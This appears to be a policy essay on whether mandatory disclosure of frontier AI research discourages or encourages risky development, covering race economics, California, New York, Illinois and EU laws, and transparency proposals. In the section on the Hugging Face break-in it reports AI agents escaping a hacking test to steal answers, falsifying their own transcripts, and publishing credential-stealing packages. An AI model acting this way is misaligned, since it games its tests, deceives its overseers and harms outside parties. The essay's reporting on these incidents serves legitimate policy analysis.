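# Does Mandatory Disclosure of Frontier AI Research Encourage or Discourage Risky Development?

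## What is disclosed, to whom, and how it enters a firm's decision

Mandatory disclosure of frontier AI research is a legal duty on frontier developers to reveal information about that research to a government office, outside experts, competitors or the public. Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. California, New York and the European Union already require them to describe some of their safety practices, and a few writers want them to disclose nearly all of their research.

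The usual argument for disclosure is that outsiders need to know about dangers to manage them. Disclosure also changes what the work is worth to the company doing it, so it may change how much risky development takes place. Risky development here means AI research or training that raises the chance of serious harm both to the firm and to people outside it. A rule that lets competitors copy a discovery reduces the reward for making it, which could discourage dangerous work, but it also makes it cheaper for those competitors to do dangerous work of their own. The outcome depends a good deal on what the company reveals, to whom, and when.

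### Kinds of information

Method disclosure reveals the algorithms, code, experiments and training choices behind a developer's results. It helps competitors most, because they can repeat the results. Capability disclosure reveals what a developer's models can do, including models it has not released. Rivals can learn from a test score that something is achievable and roughly how far behind they are, but not how to achieve it. Hazard disclosure reveals evidence that a model or a practice is dangerous, such as a test in which a model evaded its monitoring. Developers can also disclose their computing resources and their safety practices, such as how much model-written code a human expert reviews.

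In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that developers report how they split their computing power between internal use and serving customers. A shift towards internal use would indicate to outsiders that automated AI research, the use of AI systems to build better ones, is speeding up. They concede that rivals who see the same figure may feel compelled to speed up too, and suggest sending it privately to regulators or outside evaluators where that danger exists.

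The categories also overlap. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, argues that companies need to know each other's safety work in enough detail to replicate it on their own systems. Safety information that detailed will often include methods, so a law that compels useful hazard disclosure will probably also compel the disclosure of some technical knowledge.

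### Audiences and timing

Regulators and vetted evaluators can receive trade secrets in confidence, and evaluators may also check whether the company's account is true. According to Charnock and colleagues, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. A written report alone would be unlikely to have exposed them. The public usually gets only a summary with the sensitive parts removed.

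Whatever a developer discloses to the public, it also discloses to its rivals. Competitors find it socially and legally awkward to exchange detailed information in private, and Cotra reports that they learn about each other's work mainly from public papers and safety reports. Confidential reports to a regulator, by contrast, may leave competitors' knowledge and incentives largely unchanged.

The timing of disclosure matters because a firm's lead is temporary. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) contrasts AI rules, which apply mainly when a company releases a product, with drug regulation, under which companies submit trial protocols to the US Food and Drug Administration before testing begins. A developer could instead disclose as the work happens, or after a lag. Charnock and colleagues favour a report at every significant change in internal use or every 90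 days, whichever comes sooner, with some details going to regulators first and to the public after a short delay. Reports every 90 days may be frequent enough for an auditor but not for a rival deciding this month whether to hold back. The monitoring lag is the time between a firm's action and when its rival can observe it.

### From open publication to secrecy

In 2018 AI researchers routinely posted their papers online for anyone to read. That November, Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) reported that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley had become the first prominent group to stop doing so, because it worried that open results would speed progress towards an unchecked superintelligent machine. The same year, OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it published most of its research but expected to publish less in the future because of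 safety and security concerns.

Competition soon joined safety as a reason for withholding research. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withholds the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, citing both "the competitive landscape" and safety. Google had good reason to consider competition, because its researchers had published the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Economists call it a spillover when one firm's research helps other firms that don't pay for it. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reported that by February 2024 Google was sharing little about how its Gemini models worked, and Meta was the only large company still publishing freely.

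Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, then tightened its rules on publishing papers. Seven current and former scientists told the Financial Times that the purpose was to protect its competitive edge, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Stanford HAI's *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* reports that the rules included six-month embargoes, and that Meta later announced drastic cuts to FAIR, its own research laboratory. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best models with freely downloadable weights had trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average since January. If competitors generally catch up that fast, a paper published after six months has lost much of its competitive value.

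Counts of what companies release also suggest that disclosure has declined. In 2020, about as many notable models came with open-source training code as without any. In 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), developers withheld the training code for 80 of 95 notable models and made it open source for four. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies out of 100 on how much they reveal. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. These scores are weaker evidence because much of the 2024 rise came from a new procedure in which companies wrote reports for the index, and in 2025 the researchers changed the indicators and added companies. Stronger evidence comes from companies that stopped publishing a particular fact. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use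 in 2024 but not in 2025.

Wan and colleagues found that companies were most opaque about training data and training compute. Most still published tests of their models' capabilities and risks, though seldom in enough detail for an outsider to repeat them. Developers seem to consider their methods more worth guarding than their test results, which is some evidence that they would lose something valuable if forced to disclose those methods.

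### Models the public has not seen

An internal model is one that a company uses but does not offer to the public. Such models can differ from public products in more than ability. Kwon and Casper note that staff often run versions that comply with any request, and may let a model edit experimental code or launch training runs, which no customer's chatbot can do. Internal use also produces none of the user complaints, outside tests and press coverage that follow a public release, so a regulator or rival learns of it mostly when the company chooses to disclose it.

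Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, illustrates the gap. Anthropic used it widely inside the company during the later stages of development, after setting aside 24 hours to test whether it would misbehave, and estimated an average fourfold productivity gain among its staff. Anthropic published test results before release, including results that showed a large jump in hacking ability. The boundary between internal and public use has also blurred. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* records that in the first five months of 2026 developers offered several models, including Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber, only to selected organisations.

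METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 is the widest outside review so far and the first assessment of the risks of internal use to cover several companies. METR got access to the strongest internal models at four developers: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes the limits on that access. Every question needed an obvious link to the risk of a model pursuing goals its makers did not intend, so METR could not just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, companies could redact whatever they liked, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss the full material. The report still gave the public much more information than it had before, but it covers only one point in time, and a gap that changes with every training run needs to be measured repeatedly.

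*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a large gap has its own dangers, because capabilities may outrun society's ability to understand and react to them, and power becomes concentrated among the few who hold the best systems. A developer that cannot see its rivals' internal models also has to guess what they have when deciding how fast to go.

### Why a firm takes more risk than society would choose

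A company keeps much of the gain from a successful model but bears only part of the harm from a bad one. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three were at OpenAI, explains why. Customers cannot easily judge how safe a complex system is, so they underpay for safety. Many of the people an accident would hurt are neither customers nor shareholders. And a catastrophe could cost more than the company or its insurer could pay, which caps the firm's loss but not the public's.

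Competition makes this worse by creating a collective-action problem, in which everyone would do better by cooperating but each expects to gain by defecting. Suppose several developers are racing and the first to finish earns the most. If one cuts its safety testing to move faster, its expected place improves and everyone else's gets worse, so the others cut testing too. They end up in about the same order as before but with more dangerous systems, and all of them would have preferred that nobody cut testing.

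Rivalry often benefits the public even when it hurts the rivals, as in a price war. In a race to develop risky AI, the damage also falls on outsiders. Drug companies want to be first to market too, but they don't race to the bottom. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure make these companies pay for more of the harm they cause.

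The argument needs an assumption which the paper states openly, that being first carries at least a moderate advantage. In many industries latecomers do better, partly because they get the leader's research for nothing. Disclosure bears directly on this assumption, since it makes the latecomer's position more comfortable. It also bears on two of the five conditions that the paper says help rivals to cooperate: trust between developers, and a small gain for anyone who defects while the others hold back. (The remaining three are a large shared benefit from cooperation, a limited loss for a firm whose restraint the others do not return, and a heavy shared loss if everyone defects.)

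### A simple decision rule

An invented example makes the competing pressures easier to follow. Suppose a firm goes ahead with a project whenever

p·a·V − c − h·L > 0

Here p is the chance of success, V is the value of success, and a is appropriability, the share of an innovation's value that the innovator can keep from competitors. The project costs c and adds h to the probability of a serious accident, in which the firm itself would lose L.

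If p = 0.5, a = 0.8, V = 100, c = 20, h = 0.05 and L = 200, the firm's expected gain is 40, its cost is 20 and its expected loss is 10. The project is worth 10 to the firm, so the firm proceeds. But if an accident would do 1,000 of damage in total, of which the firm bears 200, the project is a net loss to society, worth 50 − 20 − 50 = −20 when all the value and harm are counted.

If disclosure lets rivals take more of the value and a falls to 0.5, the firm's result drops to −5 and it stops the project. If the firm can also copy its rivals' work, and its cost falls from 20 to 10, the result rises to +5 and the firm goes ahead. In this example the lost share costs the firm 15 and copying saves it 10, so the project is still less attractive than under secrecy. It would be more attractive if copying saved more than 15. Disclosure will probably make a project less attractive to a leader with much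 to lose and little to copy, and more attractive to a follower.

The firm chooses how carefully to work as well as whether to proceed. Suppose extra testing halves the probability of an accident from 0.05 to 0.025, but the delay lowers the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.42.

| Situation | a | c | Result without extra testing | Result with extra testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 0.8 | 20 | +10 | +8.6 |
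| Disclosure cuts the share kept | 0.5 | 20 | −5 | −4 |
| Disclosure also cuts the cost | 0.5 | 10 | +5 | +6 |

Under secrecy, the firm skips testing because it values speed more than safety. In the last row, it still goes ahead but tests first, because it has less to gain from hurrying. Disclosure can therefore make a dangerous project safer even when it doesn't stop it. These results depend on the numbers chosen.

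Disclosure can also change the remaining terms. News of who is ahead changes a firm's estimate of p, and may lead it to relax, give up or gamble. A warning about a dangerous model can also reveal that the model works, which raises what rivals expect to gain from building one. Shared safety findings lower h, which is good in itself but can lead a firm to pursue a project it would have dropped. In the middle row of the table, lowering h from 0.05 to 0.02 raises the result from −5 to +1. Exposure to regulators, courts and customers raises L. If L is 500 instead of 200, the result for the secret project in the first row falls to −5.

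The formula sets the value of holding back at zero, but in a race, a firm that holds back alone loses ground. If rivals can see one another slow down and respond in kind, each loses less by holding back. The formula also assumes that a firm discloses what the law requires. A firm that moves its most valuable work out of the law's reach keeps its 0.8 share, and everyone else knows less than before.

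## What frontier developers must disclose today, and how it is enforced

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all enacted disclosure rules for frontier developers. The three state laws follow one template: a developer must publish its safety policy, report on each model when it releases it, and tell the government about serious incidents. The state laws don't require developers to disclose how they trained a model, while the EU requires them to do so confidentially. The US federal government has a separate arrangement for early access to models, but it has not published the terms.

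### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most duties fall on large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

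A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework, a document that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime largely unsupervised, or escaping its developer's control. The framework must describe the developer's capability thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors and security for unreleased model weights. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.

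SB 53 lets companies decide what these policies contain but requires them to follow the policies, which makes their published promises enforceable. This gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise little and word it vaguely. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make in implementing the law. It describes the law's logic as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government the means to check them.

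The second public document is a transparency report, which a developer must publish by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must include basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A system card, the document that developers commonly publish alongside a new model, can serve as the report.

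Companies may redact either document where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law has no procedure for competitors or members of the public to contest a redaction.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The report to the office needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the office must produce an annual summary with the companies' names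 removed.

Only the attorney general can sue for violations, and only large developers face penalties. The penalty depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation, which is less than a day's revenue for the smallest of these developers. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

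SB 53 protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, and the company may not retaliate. SB 53's protection does not extend to reports made to journalists or competitors. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to each person who makes one.

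### Reports on internal use

SB 53 also covers unreleased models. A large developer's framework must explain how it manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. Every three months, the developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, though it can choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing.

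The word "any" means that SB 53 requires only a summary of whatever assessments the developer decides to conduct, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), which the institute published alongside proposed amendments to the law. A company can therefore limit what the state learns by examining its internal models less thoroughly. Its own framework constrains it somewhat, since it must carry out regular internal assessments if it promises them there, but the company decides what to promise.

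The office must restrict the internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and the public cannot request them. The law lets the office and the attorney general pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but it doesn't give them that permission for the summaries. Information about unreleased models would probably interest a rival more than anything else a company reports under SB 53, and it goes to the smallest audience. Charnock and colleagues propose reports on a similar schedule, every 90 days, but would eventually make some of the content public.

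The institute wants to replace these summaries with quarterly risk reports that would cover each type of catastrophic risk as well as automated AI research. The company would have to update the state within 24 hours if a risk rose substantially above the level it last reported. The institute also wants California to be able to share the reports with federal and state agencies that keep them confidential, though competitors would still not receive them.

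### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. IAPP's *The new frontier* (2026) describes how the amendment brought the act close to California's law. One change was to define large developers by revenue instead of computing power, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains.

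The remaining differences make New York the stricter state on incidents. Developers have 72 hours to report one, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That power could matter more than the deadline, because the office can clarify or add requirements without waiting for the legislature. For now, an incident report contains the same four items as in California, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. The attorney general enforces the Act, and private citizens cannot sue under it. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

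Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July 2026, is the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. *Illinois advances AI safety bill with new oversight requirements* (2026) says that the audits are annual and test whether the company complies with the Act. It also gives a revenue threshold of $500 million and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

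Illinois's law sets a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the attorney general can enforce it, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the law also gives employees confidential reporting channels and protects them from retaliation. Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit requirements do not apply until 2028, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). In September 2026, California also enacted a scheme to certify independent organisations that review AI models, which the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) mentions among the state's recent measures.

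*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, compares the three laws and concludes that mandated transparency is the right place to start, because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. This is a good argument for disclosure over fixed technical standards, but it doesn't settle whether disclosure makes companies more careful. That depends on who reads the documents and what those readers can do in response.

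Federal rules may eventually replace some of this state reporting. All three laws let a developer meet certain state duties by complying with an equivalent federal standard, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains. In California, the federal standard for incident reports must be at least roughly as strict as the state's own, but it need not require the company to send the report to California, so the state could end up with less information than it gets now.

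### The European Union

The EU AI Act calls the most capable general-purpose models "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Its main threshold for them is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's, but regulators can also designate models that use less compute, based on their capabilities, according to Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*. Providers of these models must assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission.

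The Act requires more disclosure about methods than the American laws do. Under Article 53, providers must keep technical documentation that covers their training methods and main design choices, and give it to the AI Office on request, under rules that protect trade secrets. The public gets a summary of the content used for training, from which a rival may learn something about a company's data sources but nothing about its algorithms.

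A Code of Practice explains how companies can comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI has signed. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories keep to the Code and that they can expect "increased trust". Under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, so companies risk less by coming forward. European penalties are much larger than American ones. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

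| Law | Main duties fall on | Usual deadline for incidents | Enforcer | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million revenue | 15 days | Attorney general | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers, defined by revenue | 72 hours | Attorney general | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Developers above $500 million revenue | 72 hours | Attorney general | January 2027; frameworks and audits 2028 |
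| EU AI Act | Models above 10²⁵ operations, and others by designation | Without undue delay | European Commission | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

The EU's rules are weakest for internal models. The Act applies to models that a company has placed on the EU market, and lawyers disagree about how far it covers models still in development or used only by the company's own staff.

### Early access for the US government

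An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies give the federal government access to their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration finished the framework on 1 August but showed it only to selected technology companies. These mostly did not include smaller developers or those that release their models openly. More than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the framework. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

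The coalition complains that secrecy favours the biggest companies. A developer that has read the terms can plan its tests and release dates around them, while a smaller one has to guess. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging how voluntary the arrangement is. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice, partly because the Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for several weeks.

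Early access is capability disclosure to the government alone. It might lead officials to delay a dangerous release. Competitors don't see the model directly, so early access should have little effect on the reward for building it first, unless the review delays the release long enough for others to catch up.

### Was the Hugging Face break-in reportable?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its models were responsible. Incident reporting is meant to reveal events like this, but California law may not have required OpenAI to report it.

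Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, checked the facts against the definition of a critical safety incident, which is identical in all three state laws. (Only California's was in force at the time.) Three of the four categories require actual harm:

- unauthorised access to or theft of model weights that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
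- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury

The break-in injured nobody and did nothing like $1 billion in damage, so these don't apply.

The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must also occur outside a test designed to elicit it and demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena were unsure whether the agents' conduct was deception of this kind, because the agents might simply have used every available means to solve the task. The evidence for deception has since grown stronger, as the Institute for Law & AI's later article notes that some agents falsified their own transcripts. The conduct arguably also fell outside a test designed to elicit it, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a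 real company.

The third condition is the hardest to satisfy. Greater hacking ability generally raises the potential for catastrophe, but so do most improvements in AI, and this incident did not come close to causing mass casualties. A company could decide in good faith that the law did not apply. The state would need the kind of details that a report is supposed to provide to show that the company was wrong.

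SB 53 also covers only incidents involving models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and public information does not show whether the internal model mainly responsible for the break-in exceeded that threshold. As training becomes more efficient, a growing number of dangerous models may fall below it. The institute proposes requiring frontier developers to report qualifying incidents involving any of their general-purpose models.

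In Europe, OpenAI did report the break-in to the AI Office. The legal duty was stronger there but still open to dispute. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property. "Property" here appears to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines extend the definition to serious cybersecurity breaches, and under the Code of Practice, signatories should report a breach if their model contributed to it directly or indirectly, but neither document is legally binding.

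The internal model had never been on the European market, so the Act might not have covered it. OpenAI's other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was released to the public on 9 July, when the incident was already under way. The institute thinks the Act covered the incident because Sol was involved, and that a useful report would then have to cover the internal model too. An incident involving only internal models would be harder to bring under the Act.

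OpenAI's report is weak evidence that the European duty works. The company did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded the software package registry RubyGems with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. Hugging Face's announcement had also already made the July attack public, so OpenAI had less to gain by not reporting it.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, has called the gap in California's coverage a mistake, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's earlier, broader bill, SB 1047. In a September executive order, Newsom asked state officials to recommend a new definition that covers incidents like this one. OpenAI is still subject to other laws, and in November the state's attorney general sued the company, alleging that it had misled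 the public about safety, according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026).

The institute recommends that companies report events anyone can recognise, such as a model bypassing its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack on its own, whether or not harm follows. The FRONTIER Act, a proposed federal law, is similar in that three of its four triggers require no harm, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. Agreeing on a definition of a reportable incident may still take years. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, notes that the United States had not settled on one four years after passing its 2022 law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure.

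A wider duty to report incidents also gives companies a reason not to look for them. Alongside its new definition, the institute would require companies to maintain reasonable detection procedures, though a regulator would need some technical skill to judge whether those procedures were effective.

### How much a rival can learn

Competitors can read a company's framework and learn which capabilities it tests for, which results would concern it and which safeguards it plans to apply. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers had already been publishing frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The law mainly lets rivals trust these frameworks somewhat more, because a company now faces a penalty for breaking its own. But a company that weakens its framework has up to 30 days to publish the change, which is a long delay if rivals are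 holding back because of what the framework said.

Rivals can learn about dangerous capabilities from transparency reports, but the reports usually come out with the product, when a competitor can buy access and run its own tests. SB 53 requires a report when a company deploys a model. Deployment includes offering the model only to selected customers, but not giving it to outsiders mainly to develop or evaluate it. A model kept inside the company requires no public report, however capable it is.

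Incident reports could help other developers avoid the same failure, but California's law does not authorise the state to share them with other companies. The annual summary will leave out names and trade secrets, and may appear long after the problem occurred. The institute would let the state send confidential alerts to developers exposed to the same weakness.

In the previous section's decision rule, these laws barely change a, the share of a discovery's value that the company keeps, or c, what it costs a rival to do similar work. They raise L, the company's own loss from an accident, but the state penalties add little to it for companies of this size. European fines and lawsuits that draw on a company's disclosures would raise it more. If frontier developers become more or less careful under the current rules, that will be weak evidence about what would happen if the law opened their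 research to competitors.

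## Proposals to open research to rivals, and the argument that they remove the reason to race

Under current law, a developer keeps nearly all the value of what it discovers. Several groups want to require more disclosure, mainly because of automated AI research. A company that uses each model to build the next could turn a small lead into a large one, so every competitor has a reason to hurry. *Preparing for Automated AI R&D*, an August 2026 report from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, notes that leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI to take over AI research entirely by 2028. It also describes a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to help create ways to control the pace of that work.

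The mildest proposals would require developers to file reports, mostly with the government, while the most radical would let anyone read a developer's code and run experiments on its partly trained models. Only the radical proposals would much reduce what a company gains from its own discoveries, which their supporters see as an advantage.

### Reports on automated AI research

*Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposed a framework that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. ARI had described such reports in August. Under its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), the requirement would apply to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and that spent $100 million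 or more on training in the past year. They would report every quarter, and within four business days of discovering a material change. ARI took this schedule from the reports that listed companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

The filings would rely on figures that an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power that goes to autonomous AI work and the share of that work's output that a human examines. Companies' own estimates, such as how many hours of human research the AI replaced, would only supplement them. ARI hopes the figures will help settle whether automated research leads to runaway progress or stalls. Companies currently hold the evidence on this question and have good reasons to keep it private.

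Competitors would see little of this, because the filings would be confidential. Companies would publish summaries only of their safety, evaluation and oversight work, which ARI considers less commercially sensitive, and the government would publish periodic reports on the whole industry. A developer would therefore keep its discoveries to itself, as it does now. ARI's plan could still discourage risky projects, because senior officials would be more likely to stop them. The officials could halt dangerous development for 72 hours, and for longer if they went to court.

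In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* on a measure in Congress that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies.

IFP wants more information made public than ARI does, but would make less disclosure mandatory. It asks companies to publish technical findings about how AI progress works, test results on AI research tasks, and figures on their own use of automation, including how they divide their computing power and how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones. IFP opposes requiring any of this by law. It wants Congress to require disclosure only of risk management, incidents and the documents that describe how a model should behave.

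IFP thinks companies can publish the technical findings safely because most of their competitors, in the United States and China, probably know them already. If so, publication would do little to damage anyone's competitive position or to reduce the reward for being first. IFP says breakthroughs that foreign companies lack may be less suited to publication, but those are the discoveries most worth racing for. Voluntary publication has a similar limit, since a company can withhold the findings most valuable to it.

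### Lending rivals the internal model

Internal model transparency would require a developer that starts using a model internally to offer it to researchers at rival developers. These researchers would use it remotely, as customers use a public model, and would not receive its weights.

The proposal explains its purpose with school grades. Suppose Google DeepMind's model gets an A for scientific research but a B− for coding. Anthropic could concentrate on coding until Claude gets an A−, then use Claude to build a successor that gets an A+ in science. Strength in coding would carry over to every other field, so DeepMind would have to pursue automated AI research too.

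Under the rule, DeepMind could use the same Claude as Anthropic. It could spend its own money on something Anthropic can't borrow, such as better data on scientific tasks. By combining the two, DeepMind would build the better science model, partly at Anthropic's expense. Since each company would rather have a rival pay for the coding model, the author expects all of them to invest less in it, and automated AI research to slow down without a regulator ordering it.

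The author cites Anthropic's decision in August 2025 to cut off OpenAI's access to Claude as evidence that companies value exclusive tools. Anthropic did so because OpenAI's staff were using Anthropic's coding tool ahead of the launch of GPT-5. The episode suggests that a strong model helps a competitor. But OpenAI had been able to use Claude until then, and the two companies were racing anyway. The rule would extend rivals' access only to the period between a model's first internal use and its release. If that period is a few weeks, the effect on incentives will probably be small, but it could grow if companies start keeping their best models internal for longer.

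Under the rule, a regulator would only need to decide whether rivals can use the same model as the developer's own staff, not whether the model is safe. The United States could start alone, but American developers would then give up some of their lead while Chinese developers could continue without the restriction. The author thinks China would probably join later because the rule helps whoever is behind.

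It isn't clear which companies would qualify for access, or how to stop a developer from offering a weakened version of its model or charging an absurdly high price. If the leader can charge enough to recover its research costs, it keeps most of its reason to build the model, whereas a very low price would make free-riding easy. A developer with plenty of spare computing power could also run far more copies for its own researchers than it sells to competitors.

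Besides using the model as a tool, rivals might train their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation, and so copy some of its abilities. IFP wants the US government to help companies prevent this. If internal model transparency allowed distillation, the leader would lose more than the author's example suggests.

### Research inside a guarded site

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, has designed two systems that would disclose more, as part of *Plan A*, its plan for the arrival of superintelligence. Cotra describes Plan A as an arms control deal in which the United States and China regulate frontier development together, so that neither has to fear the other cutting corners. The two governments would limit the speed of algorithmic progress directly, and disclosure would be a second safeguard that takes away the reward for racing. The project therefore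 doesn't claim that disclosure would be enough without the deal.

Under filtered transparency, nearly all AI research would take place inside a guarded site that holds the researchers and their computers. American and Chinese auditors would work there too. The site would send out reports, which both governments would approve and could redact. It would also send finished models to the data centres that serve customers. Researchers would go in and out, and the project expects most leaks of algorithms to come from what they remember.

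How much a rival learns depends on how much is redacted. The system would be close to full publication with very few redactions, but with many it would resemble a third design, algorithmic security, under which the researchers and auditors couldn't leave the site or communicate with anyone outside.

### Total research transparency

The project's preferred design is total research transparency, under which nearly all frontier research would be public as it happens. Data centres would be split into two kinds. Inference data centres would run approved models for customers. Anyone could send a request, but only verified model outputs could leave, which would protect the weights. Research data centres would handle experiments and training runs, and any AI that does AI research would have to run there. Technology companies would still own the research centres, with several companies on each campus,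 and American and Chinese monitors would make sure that each company logged its work.

The logs would go into two databases inside the research data centre. The opaque database would hold the model weights, the values a model computes as it runs, some of the training data and some training settings. No human, including the developer's staff, could look at it. The transparent database would hold everything else, such as code, prompts and the models' written reasoning. People inside the site could read it directly, and outsiders could request anything in it.

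Material that an outsider requests would go into a third database, open to everyone, which would also record whatever the researchers send in or take out. The system would cap outgoing data at about 1 megabyte per second. Outsiders would bid for that capacity at auction, but everyone could read the results for free. A company might therefore wait for a rival to pay for the information it wants, at the risk of getting it later.

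The cap works because a description of an algorithm is much smaller than a model. One megabyte holds several hundred pages of plain text, so a full description of a new training method could leave within seconds. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take nearly 12 days even if nothing else used the capacity. Twelve days isn't very long, and a smaller model would take less. The cap is only one of the protections, along with the ban on viewing the opaque database and the public record of everything that leaves.

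Anyone could also buy computing time inside the research data centres, with the same access as a developer's own researchers. A professor or a competitor could run experiments on a half-trained model, watch its error rate fall during training, or pay for an AI to search the logs and write a report. Rivals would see work in progress as well as results, so the monitoring lag would be very short.

| Proposal | What a rival would get | Required by law? | Effect on the developer's exclusive advantage |
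|---|---|---|---|
| ARI's reports | Summaries of safety, evaluation and oversight | Yes | Very small |
| IFP's reports | Technical findings and company figures that developers choose to publish, plus risk management | Only for risk management, incidents and model behaviour | Small |
| Internal model transparency | Use of the internal model | Yes | Large for research tools, smaller for data and algorithms |
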